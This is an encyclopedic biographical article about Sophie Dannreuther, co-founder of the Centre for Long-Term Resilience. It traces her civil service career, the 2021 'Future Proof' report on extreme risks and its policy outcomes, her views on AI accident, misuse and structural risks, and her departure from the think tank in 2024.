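# Sophie Dannreuther: from the UK civil service to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

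## From the civil service to founding a think tank, up to 2020

Sophie Dannreuther is a former British civil servant who co-founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks such as engineered pandemics and the misuse of artificial intelligence. She and Angus Mercer, another civil servant, set it up in November 2019, and she was its director for several years. She no longer holds that post, though many profiles still list it. She also held the legal office of company director until 31 December 2024, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial copy of the filings made by CLTR's registered company. Before CLTR, she worked in seven government departments and helped to start a careers network for civil servants. In 2021 she co-wrote "Future Proof", a report on how Britain could prepare for the worst disasters.

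CLTR uses "extreme risk" to mean a high-impact threat of global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could cause enormous loss of life across the world, and a rough threshold is the death of 10% of the human population, or more than 800 million people today. An existential risk is worse because it threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A collapse of civilisation would be existential if it were permanent, even if millions of people survived. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt what they had lost.

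### Government posts

Most of what is public about Dannreuther's time in government comes from a short author profile by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She worked "across seven government departments", and her last posts were at the Cabinet Office, where she was a strategy consultant, and at the Department for International Development (DFID), where her job covered policy and partnerships. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across the government. DFID was the overseas aid ministry until the government merged it into the Foreign Office in 2020, the year after Dannreuther left.

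CSER gives Dannreuther's job titles but not her duties, so her day-to-day work remains unclear. The number of jobs is also slightly ambiguous, since working "across" seven departments could mean seven employers in turn, or fewer jobs with some serving several departments at once. *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), an interview in Prospect magazine, describes Dannreuther and Mercer as having left "senior jobs in Whitehall", meaning central government. This journalist's summary of both careers clearly fits Mercer, who was DFID's head of external affairs, but Dannreuther's titles don't show how senior she was. Without a civil service grade, it is safer to leave her rank open. Neither CSER nor Prospect names the other five departments, dates the posts or mentions where Dannreuther studied.

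### HIPE

While still in government, Dannreuther co-founded the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a network that helped civil servants do more good through their careers. Civil servants can move between roles and departments, and HIPE aimed to help them find the roles where they could achieve most, build the skills for those roles and meet colleagues with similar goals.

One of the best descriptions of how HIPE worked is in EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019), a grant report. EA Funds distributes donations within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. HIPE researched which civil service career paths had the most impact, shared the findings with officials, and coached the keenest and most promising of them in depth. The fund managers compared this to 80,000 Hours, which does much the same for people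 choosing careers in general. They thought the model had worked there and wanted to see someone try it elsewhere.

Until 2019 volunteers ran HIPE alongside their government jobs. In the last week of August that year, two funds within EA Funds made grants to it. The EA Meta Fund gave $40,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $60,000 to Samuel Hilton, who applied on behalf of the HIPE team and later co-wrote "Future Proof". EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) explains that the larger grant covered part of the cost of a full-time staff member placed within the Cabinet Office for two years, along with some office and travel expenses. The Cabinet Office was willing to provide a desk and pay some of the overheads. The smaller grant was also for a two-year, full-time role inside a government department, so the two funds were very probably paying for the same job.

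Helen Toner, the fund manager who wrote the case for the $60,000, took the Cabinet Office's contribution as a good sign, since a department is unlikely to give desk space to a project its staff have no use for. There was less evidence that HIPE had changed anyone's career. It had no robust way of tracking its impact, and Toner hoped to see a fuller evaluation before any renewal. The Meta Fund's managers called their grant experimental and said that it rested largely on the idea and on the reputation of the two founding volunteers, who by then were mainly busy with other projects. Government rules prevented HIPE from hiring until it had the money, so the managers made the grant before the team had been hired.

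The report does not name the two volunteers. Dannreuther may well have been one of them, since she co-founded HIPE and was about three months from leaving government.

HIPE hoped that the government would eventually take over the whole cost, if the network could show that it improved policy-making, staff wellbeing or staff retention. It later changed its name to Impactful Government Careers. EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers (organization)*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists its services as workshops and events, research, and one-to-one coaching.

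Neither CSER nor Prospect explains how Dannreuther came to work on extreme risks. Her part in starting HIPE is only weak evidence that effective altruism led her there. The network advised civil servants on their careers, whatever their policy area, and people help to start such networks for many reasons, which may differ from their funders' reasons.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says it was influenced by "some of the ideas of effective altruism", chiefly the focus on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. These are problems where a great deal is at stake, few people are working on a solution, and extra effort has a decent chance of helping. It also cites risk management in private companies, civil service reform, global health security and concern for the victims of disasters such as Covid-19, among other influences. This account describes the organisation's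 ideas and does not explain how Dannreuther herself came to the field.

### Leaving Whitehall

Dannreuther and Mercer left their government jobs in November 2019 to set up the think tank. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been Head of External Affairs at DFID and a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office there, according to CSER. Before that he had helped run a London public affairs consultancy whose clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Both founders had worked at DFID and may have met there, though CSER does not say so.

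They first called the organisation Alpenglow, and CLTR still operates through a company named Alpenglow Group Limited, formed on 11 November 2019. It is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits. Such a company has no shareholders, so it pays no dividends, and its members promise to contribute a set sum if it closes with unpaid debts.

Dannreuther became a director of the company on 18 December 2020, about thirteen months after it was formed, according to Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, an entry in the official UK company register. Directors are legally responsible for how a company is run, whether or not they also work there. Mercer had been a director since the company began, and was the only one for the first fifteen weeks. Niel Bowerman joined the board on 24 February 2020, followed by Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson on 6 March.

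The three outsiders brought a different kind of knowledge from that of the founders. Bowerman's occupation in the register is AI policy specialist, and Bowerman had done background work on AI policy at 80,000 Hours. Leung appears as a researcher and Nelson as a research scholar. Mercer and Dannreuther knew how departments worked, and the new directors came from the research side, which suited an organisation whose purpose was to put officials in touch with academics. The line between board and staff was also fairly porous. Leung and Nelson both became co-authors of "Future Proof", and Nelson, who left the board in May 2023, appears in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* as head of biosecurity policy. (Biosecurity means protection against dangerous diseases, whether they arise naturally, escape from a laboratory or serve as weapons.)

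These dates have caused some confusion about when CLTR began and when Dannreuther joined it. TIME's profile of Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, says the think tank was established in 2020. November 2019 is better supported, because the company's registration and Prospect's account of the founders' departure from Whitehall independently point to that month. TIME doesn't explain its date, which may reflect CLTR's first full year of work and the year its board grew beyond one person.

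Prospect places Dannreuther at the organisation from the start. Her late appointment as a company director doesn't conflict with that, because Companies House records legal offices, not employment, and founders can work for an organisation without sitting on its board. Neither source gives the exact day she began work or shows whether the organisation could pay her then.

### The first year

CSER describes the think tank's purpose as connecting policymakers with leading academics who work on long-term challenges. Dannreuther led its engagement with academics and its work on how institutions make decisions and how to communicate extreme risks. This description of her role comes from a profile written when the organisation was already called CLTR, so it may not apply to the first months, when the think tank presumably had few staff.

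The early agenda was also wider than the later one. An early version of the EA Forum wiki entry on CLTR listed its focuses as AI, biosecurity and climate change. By September 2023, editors had removed climate change and added risk management, meaning identifying, assessing and reducing risks of every kind. Early on, CLTR looked briefly at British policy on global development and animal welfare, neither of which is an extreme risk in the sense defined above. Such exploration is not surprising for a new think tank that was still finding out where officials would listen.

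Dannreuther also had a personal tie to Cambridge through CSER, which lists her as a research affiliate, separately from its distinguished fellows and alumni. The list gives no date for the affiliation, so it's unclear from the list whether the connection goes back to the founding or grew out of the work on "Future Proof". Whittlestone also had ties to both organisations, having held a post at CSER before moving to CLTR.

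Covid-19 reached Britain within about three months of the founders' departure. Dannreuther and Mercer had already given up their jobs, and the company already existed, so the pandemic cannot have been the reason for starting a think tank on extreme risks, but it did change the audience. In the Prospect interview three years later, Dannreuther said that in 2019 people often knew little about these subjects, and that the pandemic had given "many, many more people" direct experience of an extreme risk.

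Covid-19 killed millions of people but fell far short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, so she was using "extreme risk" in its broad sense of a high-impact threat with global reach. Her claim is modest and plausible, but it is a recollection by someone whose organisation stood to gain from the change. She also spoke of "people" in general, and did not say in the interview how much more officials in particular came to know or care about extreme risks. Having lived through one pandemic may make a worse one easier to imagine, as Prospect suggests, without teaching officials much about the other risks on CLTR's list, such as AI.

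It is unclear who funded this work in 2020. The two earliest grants on the EA Forum wiki date from the first half of 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the much larger of the two, a recommended $1,013,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for the general support of Alpenglow Group Limited. Only two of Tallinn's other grants in that round were bigger.

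To set its figures, the fund asked six people, called Recommenders, to estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation. They adjusted their estimates as they talked to one another. Tallinn and a second donor, Jed McCaleb, then decided how far to defer to each Recommender, and could make final changes. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one Recommender finds exciting over projects that all of them find acceptable, although any Recommender could veto a public endorsement. The million dollars therefore shows that somebody with influence in the process thought very highly of Alpenglow, and that nobody objected enough to block it. The sum was a recommendation, and the fund warned that some grants in the round might fall through for practical reasons.

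In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Michelle Hutchinson described the smaller grant, $100,000 for CLTR, as preliminary, with a fuller investigation to follow if the organisation still needed money by the next round. Hutchinson judged that CLTR had so far succeeded in getting to know the relevant researchers and policymakers, and that concrete results were only beginning to appear.

CLTR's plan depended on bringing ideas into government from longtermist research, which starts from the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. Hutchinson's main worry was that this research might not be producing enough specific policy recommendations. If it wasn't, good contacts on both sides would achieve very little, because the researchers would have nothing a department could act on. The money went out in April 2021, and two months later CLTR published "Future Proof", which contained many proposals.

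## The 2021 report "Future Proof" and what became of its proposals

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made nineteen recommendations for the British government to act on within twelve months. Toby Ord, the first of the three lead authors, was a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had written *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Eight specialists contributed to the sections: Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett on biosecurity, Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung on AI, Samuel Hilton on risk management, and Haydn Belfield on research funding.

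No passage of the report can safely be credited to Dannreuther. The section on how government manages risk fits the work on institutional decision-making that CSER credits to her, but Hilton is the section's named contributor, and its central proposal follows a paper that Ord had written for his Oxford institute. Dannreuther put her name to the whole report and helped to promote it. She restated its case in an article written with Ord. The week after publication, Matthew Clifford interviewed her, Mercer and Lewis in a podcast episode also called *Future Proof*.

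### The argument

"Future Proof" argues for acting quickly on the prediction that the public willingness to pay for prevention created by Covid-19 would not last. Ord and his co-authors compared it to an immune response, which protects for a while and then fades. They pointed to a pattern of "panic and neglect" in global health, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then lose interest. They therefore proposed safeguards that would outlast that interest, including a law requiring each new government to confirm a long-term strategy and an endowment for a new risk institute so that later spending rounds couldn't cut off its funding.

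They also warned against preparing only for a repeat of the last disaster. Before 2020, British planners assumed the next pandemic would be influenza and had no plan for a lockdown. In the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government had suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Ord and his co-authors thought pathogens released by accident or on purpose were a greater worry this century than natural ones. They were disappointed that the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 review of security, defence and foreign policy, barely mentioned such releases.

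The report also includes Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice*, that the world has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, or about 1 in 550 each year if the risk is constant. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so the estimate can't be checked against past cases and is best treated as one expert's judgement. Someone who finds it far too high could still accept most of the recommendations, because the financial case for them is based on the cost of Covid-19 instead.

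The authors rated how much attention the government was already giving each area. Green meant an extensive focus, amber a limited one and red almost total neglect. Biosecurity was rated amber/red, AI and risk management amber, and research funding green/amber. These were comparative judgements made without a scoring formula. The report had no separate sections on climate change or nuclear security, which the authors called perhaps the best-known extreme risks. They chose biosecurity and AI because policymakers gave those much less attention.

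### The main proposals

The largest proposed reform was to manage extreme risks through "three lines of defence", a model common in industry. One group is responsible for managing a risk, a second checks the first group's work, and an independent third group audits both.

In the government's version, the first line would be small units of two to six civil servants inside departments. For instance, a unit in the business and energy department might look after the electrical grid and plan for solar storms and cyberattacks. The second line would be an Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign a risk to a minister and demand a better plan if the existing one was weak. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and accountable to Parliament, whose staff would have security clearances to read the classified plans. "Future Proof" puts the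 cost of this reform, together with improvements to the NSRA, at £8.3 million a year.

"Future Proof" anticipated the objection that its proposal would create another silo, cut off from the rest of government. It argued that the main problem was accountability more than coordination, because without a Chief Risk Officer nobody was responsible for risk as a whole, and urgent business kept pushing it aside. The report also proposed an oversight committee to connect the three lines. A cheaper alternative was to have the National Audit Office do the auditing, though it would lack the institute's expertise in extreme risks.

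"Future Proof" proposed a red team, costing £800,000 a year, that would look for weaknesses by playing an adversary or running through a disaster. It would be a standing group of experts with security clearance, and its scenarios would include a virus escaping from a laboratory and the country losing its internet connection. The report noted that a red team can discover vulnerabilities that would be harmful to publish, and that a poor one can give officials false confidence.

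On biosecurity, "Future Proof" proposed that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the physical DNA. Screening means checking the sequence against those of dangerous pathogens before making it. The rule would also cover imported DNA, since a buyer refused by one company could otherwise try a less careful one abroad. The report allowed for industry self-regulation at first, but proposed that the government push for regulation if that left gaps. It also proposed regulating the machines that make DNA, because a person who owns one doesn't need a supplier.

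The most expensive item was £35 million a year for computing power. Many advances in machine learning depended on computing budgets that universities and charities couldn't afford, and the authors thought this pushed research towards short-term aims. A public fund would give researchers free or subsidised computing for work on AI safety and other socially beneficial uses, such as medical diagnosis and checking commercial AI systems for flaws. In an article on launch day, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk supported the call for research money by citing another of Ord's estimates, that the world spends around $100 million on reducing existential risk, less than it spends on ice cream each year.

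"Future Proof" also proposed that Britain keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons. Citing past near misses, it argued that automation would raise the chance of an accidental launch without a matching benefit. The Ministry of Defence would first work out how to make a credible promise, then make it and seek an international agreement. Making the promise credible would be difficult because other countries can't easily inspect the software in a nuclear command system, and the report leaves the problem of verification to the ministry.

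### What it would cost

Ten of the nineteen recommendations had a stated cost. Nine of these costs were annual, and the other was a one-off £3 million prize for software to help doctors identify unknown pathogens from the genetic material in a patient's sample.

| Proposal | £ million a year |
|---|---:|
| Computing power for AI research | 35.0 |
| Chief Risk Officer, three lines of defence and NSRA changes | 8.3 |
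| Safety regulator for defence software | 5.0 |
| Technical AI experts in government | 1.5 |
| One body responsible for all biological threats | 1.0 |
| Biosecurity council and liaison officer | 1.0 |
| Red team | 0.8 |
| Tracking progress in AI | 0.6 |
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **53.4** |

The total of £53.4 million a year for the whole package and the break-even calculation below are this report's own. "Future Proof" put the cost of Covid-19 to Britain at over £300 billion in 2020. The package would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a £300 billion loss by about 1 in 5,600 (53.4 million divided by 300 billion). If the chance of such a loss is 1 in 100 each year, the package would have to reduce it to about 1 in 102.

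That is a low threshold, but the calculation leaves a lot out. The £300 billion is based on a rise in the forecast government deficit for 2020/21, from £55 billion to £394 billion. It therefore counts extra borrowing, some of which went to households and firms as support, and excludes deaths and most private losses. On the cost side, nine recommendations have no price, including DNA screening and more research on AI safety. The calculation also assumes that the price estimates are right, that the benefits arrive as soon as the money is spent, and that a pound saved in a disaster is worth the same as a pound spent today.

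A bigger weakness is that almost any cheap proposal looks good next to £300 billion. The Chief Risk Officer package would break even with a reduction of about 1 in 36,000, but that doesn't show a Chief Risk Officer would achieve even this much. About two-thirds of the money would go on computing power, which has little to do with preventing another Covid-19. The calculation makes it hard to reject the package as too expensive, but it doesn't show whether each part would work.

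"Future Proof" also proposed changing how the Treasury values future benefits. The Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, used a discount rate of 3.5% a year, so a £1 million benefit thirty years away counted as about £356,000 today. Part of that rate reflects a preference for having things sooner, and "Future Proof" proposed setting that part to zero. This would raise the estimated value of protection against rare disasters, because much of its benefit may come decades after the spending.

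### The Chief Risk Officer

The risk-management proposals are the easiest to trace after 2021 because parliamentary committees took up similar ideas and the government had to respond. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning also recommended a Chief Risk Officer to lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience.

Two of the most senior civil servants objected the next month, according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer*. Alex Chisholm of the Cabinet Office thought departments might start to treat risk as somebody else's problem. Chris Wormald of the health department doubted anyone could do a job of that size. Meg Hillier, who chaired the Commons committee questioning them, replied that every major company had a chief risk officer and the government already had chief medical and scientific officers.

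Both men were answering the Lords committee, so some of their criticism does not apply to CLTR's version. "Future Proof" proposed leaving each risk with its department and keeping ministers accountable for it. But it also proposed giving the new office "overall responsibility for risk management across Government", the sort of phrase that worried Chisholm. Wormald's objection seems weaker, because a Chief Risk Officer would not need to know more about viruses than the health department does, only enough to notice that a plan is missing, untested or unfunded.

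The government never appointed a Chief Risk Officer. In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers promised to consider the idea further and warned against weakening the accountability of those who manage risks. The government's *Resilience Framework* of December 2022 created a Resilience Directorate to work on prevention and preparation. In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed this and other changes but regretted that the framework did not mention a Chief Risk Officer or the three lines. By February 2024, when the Public Accounts Committee (2024) took evidence on resilience, there was a Head of the Government Risk Profession. This role is closer to the one Chisholm had said he would accept, in which someone spreads good practice while departments remain responsible for their own risks.

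Even the Resilience Directorate lasted only until 2025, when the government merged it again with the unit that handles immediate crises. In 2023 James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, had called their separation a welcome step because long-term work had suffered in the past. In its progress report on resilience, the UK Government (2026) presented the merger as a move towards practical delivery and confirmed that lead departments are still responsible for their risks.

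### Independent scrutiny and red teams

The proposal for a National Extreme Risks Institute fared slightly better. The public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended a similar independent body, set up by law to advise on preparedness for the largest emergencies. The UK Government (2025) agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny but refused to create the body. Instead, it chose panels of experts, each with a chair from outside government, to examine the most serious risks one at a time. Ministers promised to publish the panels' conclusions where security allowed. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025.

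These panels do part of the institute's job by bringing in outsiders, and publication would make bad plans harder to ignore. But the Cabinet Office decides when to convene them, through its own training academy, whereas the institute would have had permanent staff, its own funding and direct access to Parliament. A government that lost interest could let the panels lapse fairly quietly, which is what "Future Proof" was meant to prevent.

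The red-teaming proposal came closest to success. In 2026 the government set up its first dedicated function to red-team its assessment of how ready the country is for emergencies. The red team covered all 23 response capabilities in the assessment, and officials say they are acting on the findings. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't judge how rigorously the red team challenged it. The exercise also tested existing capabilities, whereas CLTR had asked for a permanent team that would run frequent scenario exercises. The government planned a broader capability for autumn 2026.

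"Future Proof" acknowledged that the Integrated Review had already made red-teaming a priority, so it is hard to give CLTR much credit for this. The Covid-19 inquiry later went further, recommending red teams with people from outside the civil service, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

### Risk assessment and biosecurity

"Future Proof" criticised the NSRA for tending to leave out future and unlikely risks. The government has since begun to look up to five years ahead for some risks, instead of two. It kept the two-year period for many malicious threats, such as terrorism, because it thought predictions about them became too uncertain beyond that. CLTR replied that even five years was too short for some catastrophic risks and asked for 15 to 25 years.

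In 2025 the government also published its first public analysis of chronic risks, which are long-lasting problems that gradually weaken the country. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of them, with technology and biosecurity among its seven themes. It gives slower dangers a place in official planning but only partly answers the complaint, because extreme risks can also be acute, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience pointed out in 2023. An engineered pandemic, for example, could arrive in weeks.

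The biosecurity proposals had mixed results. In 2023 the government published a new Biological Security Strategy covering the full range of biological risks, and made one minister responsible for reporting on it to Parliament each year. That provides some of the accountability CLTR wanted from a single biosecurity body. But ministers had announced a review of the old strategy before "Future Proof" appeared, and had already declined to commit to a national biosecurity centre when another parliamentary committee suggested one. In October 2024 the government issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders. This matched the first step "Future Proof" proposed, self-regulation, but did not guarantee that suppliers would screen every order.

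### How much influence did CLTR have?

The report was well received. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it to leaders around the world, and several politicians endorsed it in its opening pages. Two of the endorsers, Martin Rees and Des Browne, had ties to CSER, where several of the contributors worked, so their praise wasn't fully independent. None of this shows that a minister changed a policy because of the report.

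The longer NSRA horizon is a good test of CLTR's influence because CLTR wanted that specific change. CLTR welcomed it in December 2022 without claiming credit. The Lords committee had recommended a five-year period, and the government agreed to the change in a review that drew on advice from the Royal Academy of Engineering and several hundred other contributors. People connected to CLTR may have helped indirectly. Whittlestone, for example, co-wrote CSER's evidence to the Lords committee. But the government also said it had identified many of the committee's improvements itself, which makes it very hard to isolate any one group's effect.

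The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer was also not unique to CLTR. In April 2022, the Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) pointed to several recent calls for one.

Funders' support is weaker evidence still. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes CLTR as giving direct advice to senior officials, and Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* records a grant of £4 million over three years, with up to £3 million more in matching funds. Large donors presumably looked into CLTR's work before funding it, but a grant shows what they hoped the money would do, and they have some interest in believing they chose well.

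The best independent evidence is of CLTR's access to Parliament. In March 2023 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy heard from Ginns as one of four expert witnesses in its *UK Resilience* (2023) session, so MPs and peers thought CLTR's view worth hearing. He told them that the government's plans were a step in the right direction, but that the government still had no Chief Risk Officer and there was no independent resilience institute.

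## Leading CLTR, speaking about AI, and leaving, 2021 to 2026

When CLTR published "Future Proof" in June 2021, its only staff were Dannreuther and Mercer. By December it was hiring.

### From two people to fifteen

On 17 December 2021 CLTR named its first two recruits, Jess Whittlestone and Gabriella Overödder. According to CLTR's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021), the organisation planned to have six people by summer 2022, with Overödder managing the expansion day to day. She started immediately as Operations Manager and Strategy Adviser. She had previously run Effective Altruism Sweden and done contract work for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that HIPE resembled.

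Whittlestone was due to start in March 2022 as Head of AI Policy, developing CLTR's recommendations on AI and arguing for them in government. She had been deputy director of a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge and had advised the government's Office for AI. CLTR had relied on outside contributors, including Whittlestone, for most of the technical knowledge in "Future Proof", and hiring her gave it a specialist on staff.

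"Future Proof" had rated biosecurity as slightly more neglected by government than AI, so CLTR may have hired an AI specialist first because of who was available, not because AI was a higher priority. A biosecurity specialist, Sophie Rose, came later. *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work* describes her as a former research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a co-founder of 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that represents people who want to join high-impact medical studies. Cassidy Nelson then became Head of Biosecurity Policy, with Rose working alongside her.

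According to Endole's summary of the company's accounts, CLTR had 15 employees in the year to 30 November 2024, seven more than the year before. A copy of CLTR's team page archived in May 2024 names only 11 people, including the founders, but the page may have lagged behind new arrivals or left out some part-time staff.

The accounts also show that CLTR held £3.84 million in cash, £1.08 million more than a year earlier, but had net assets of only £272 because its liabilities almost equalled its assets. Non-profits often record a grant as a liability until they have done the work it pays for. A large grant spread over several years would produce this pattern, so the low figure probably doesn't mean that CLTR was in trouble.

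### The Prospect interview

Dannreuther's fullest known public statement about AI is an interview that Prospect published on 8 December 2022, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, she divided the risks from AI into three kinds.

The first kind is accidents. A small one would be a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, and a large one would be a national transport network going down, "or worse". Prospect links this to a problem that worries scientists: human values are messy and contradictory, and an AI might follow its instructions to the letter and still cause harm because its makers left out some of what they cared about.

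Her second kind is deliberate misuse. If AI has become part of critical national infrastructure, she said, malicious people could do "huge and very sudden harm". The third kind is structural. Somebody might use AI to set up "a system of the world that works for you", which could make a particular set of values or way of life very hard to reverse.

Prospect also cited Ord's one in six estimate. Dannreuther hesitated to make a similar calculation, but she counted herself an optimist. Her hesitation isn't a rejection of Ord's figure, which appears in the report she wrote with him. Her optimism doesn't imply a low estimate either, since someone can think a disaster is fairly likely on present trends but that people will probably change course. Prospect doesn't record which outcome she was optimistic about.

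### Accidents, misuse and structure

The same three categories appear in the same order in the title of a 2019 article by the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure". The article is probably the source of Dannreuther's division, directly or indirectly. Prospect doesn't mention it, and the idea had had three years to spread among people working on AI policy, including her colleagues.

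Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the third category, structural risk, because they thought the first two, accidents and misuse, left something out. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend, and misuse happens when a person uses a system to do harm. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the damage. A structural risk arises earlier, from the way a technology changes people's incentives and options, and it can lead to harm even if every machine works properly and nobody wants the result.

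Suppose two nuclear powers adopt AI that speeds up their military decisions. Each then gives its officers less time to check a warning, for fear that the other will act first. War becomes more likely, even without malice from either government or a fault in their systems.

Dannreuther's example is different because someone is to blame. If a ruler or a company uses AI to impose its values on everybody else, most people would call that misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second category would cover it without the third.

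There are two ways to defend her classification. One is that the person responsible may mean well. A government that builds its idea of fairness into automated courts, schools and welfare offices might expect everyone to benefit, and "misuse" is a strange word for that. The other is that the harm lies mainly in how long the arrangement lasts. The institutions might keep enforcing the old values even after their founders died or changed their minds. Prospect's summary, that AI could "bake in bad societal values", doesn't require a culprit. Whether the example counts as structural or as misuse therefore depends on whether the emphasis is on the system's permanence or on the person who starts it.

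The label affects what a government would do. It can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous systems and punishing those who abuse them. Neither measure helps much if the values become fixed through thousands of ordinary purchases by well-meaning departments. A government worried about that would want to keep automated decisions open to appeal and be able to replace the systems later.

Permanence also connects this example to existential risk. A world locked into bad values might have no disaster and no unusual number of deaths, but it could still permanently destroy humanity's potential. Of the three kinds of risk she described, this one would be the easiest to miss by counting casualties.

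Her other two examples are also hard to tell apart. Both can involve infrastructure that depends on AI, and a transport network could stop because of a software fault or an attack. Dividing them by cause helps with prevention (testing for faults, security against attackers) but matters less to those who have to get the trains running again. Her misuse example is also slightly unusual because the attackers might be exploiting a weakness in somebody else's AI, whereas misuse more often means using AI as a tool, for example to design a pathogen.

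The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page still includes major accidents from AI in critical infrastructure. It now also lists pandemics engineered with AI, AI-driven threats to democracies, and "the handover of increasing control of important decisions to AI". The handover is a better example of a structural risk than the one Dannreuther gave in 2022, because people could give up control through a series of decisions that each seem sensible, without anyone planning the outcome.

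### Writing and speaking on resilience

AI was only part of Dannreuther's public work. In late 2022 she joined the panel *How can the government strengthen the UK's resilience?* at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how to make government more effective. The other speakers were Mike Adamson, chief executive of the British Red Cross; Fleur Anderson, then a Labour shadow Cabinet Office minister; and Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative minister. Storms, heatwaves and the pandemic had prompted the discussion, so she was there to speak about preparing for long-term risks in general.

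At the time of the Prospect interview, Dannreuther and a colleague were working out what CLTR should next contribute to the government's resilience strategy, which Prospect expected in the coming months. The UK Government's *Government to strengthen national resilience* (2022) announced the publication of the strategy, named the Resilience Framework, on 19 December, much sooner than Prospect had expected. The framework called for a "whole of society" approach to emergencies. CLTR published a response by James Ginns and Dannreuther two days later.

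Ginns and Dannreuther complained in part that the government had promised more. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then the responsible minister, had described a full strategy and a "fundamental step change", and spoken of the need to understand humanity's prospects against AI. They wanted the framework to feature AI, climate and biological risks more prominently, as the Cabinet Office had originally wanted.

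The framework did not include a Chief Risk Officer, but they thought the new Head of Resilience could serve as a substitute. The official would need real powers of oversight and would need to report to two people: the chair of the ministerial committee on resilience, ideally the prime minister, and the chair of an independent resilience institute. If ministers preferred to ignore a warning, the official could presumably take it to the institute's chair. They proposed modelling the institute on the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament set up by law to scrutinise the government from outside.

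They also wanted the government to assess how vulnerable the country was to each risk, alongside the risk's likelihood and impact. A power cut and a cyberattack might look equally likely and harmful on paper, for instance, but hospitals might have generators for the first and no plan for the second. Measuring vulnerability would show where more work was needed, and Ginns and Dannreuther wanted a named person accountable for doing it by a deadline. They thought the slow-moving catastrophic and existential risks might need their own register, and they proposed that Britain press for an international forum devoted to extreme risks.

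Two people signed the response, so it doesn't show which ideas were Dannreuther's. The sections on risk governance match Ginns's job as head of risk management policy. Other CLTR work from this period has no individual byline. CLTR's *Update to the Integrated Review inquiry*, which introduces its evidence to the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, credits "the team". One of the four recommendations was for outsiders to run regular workshops on risk for senior officials from different departments. That is close to the work on institutional decision-making that Dannreuther had once led, but the resemblance isn't enough to show that she was the author.

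### Head of External Affairs

Dannreuther's role narrowed as CLTR hired specialists. Her earlier duties had included engaging with academics and communicating extreme risks, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Sophie Dannreuther*. By May 2024, CLTR listed her as "Founder, Director & Head of External Affairs".

External affairs usually means dealing with the press, politicians and partner organisations, so her new job probably grew out of her communication work. By then CLTR had a head of policy for each of its main subjects. Several of them came from research and could talk to academics as colleagues, so there was less need for a founder to do it. They also spoke for CLTR on technical matters, as Ginns did in Parliament.

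The board changed in a similar way. All three outsiders who had joined in 2020 had left by February 2024, according to Companies House. Their replacements were Richard Parr, an adviser to the Good Food Institute Europe, and Anna-Joy Rickard, who worked on the Sahel region of Africa at the Tony Blair Institute. CLTR now employed its own specialists in AI and biosecurity, and could look for different experience in its directors.

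### The departure

Dannreuther stopped being a director of CLTR's company on 31 December 2024. She also stopped being a "person with significant control" that day, a legal term for someone with a large say over a British company. In a company without shareholders, such as CLTR's, this usually means someone who holds more than a quarter of the votes or can appoint most of the board.

According to filings listed by Endole, Overödder, by then chief of staff, and Piers Millett, who had contributed to the biosecurity section of "Future Proof", became company directors on 20 November 2024. Overödder also became a person with significant control the same day, though the company filed that notice on 31 December, together with the notices about Dannreuther. The six-week overlap suggests an orderly, planned handover rather than a sudden exit, but boards also appoint people for reasons unrelated to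 a departure.

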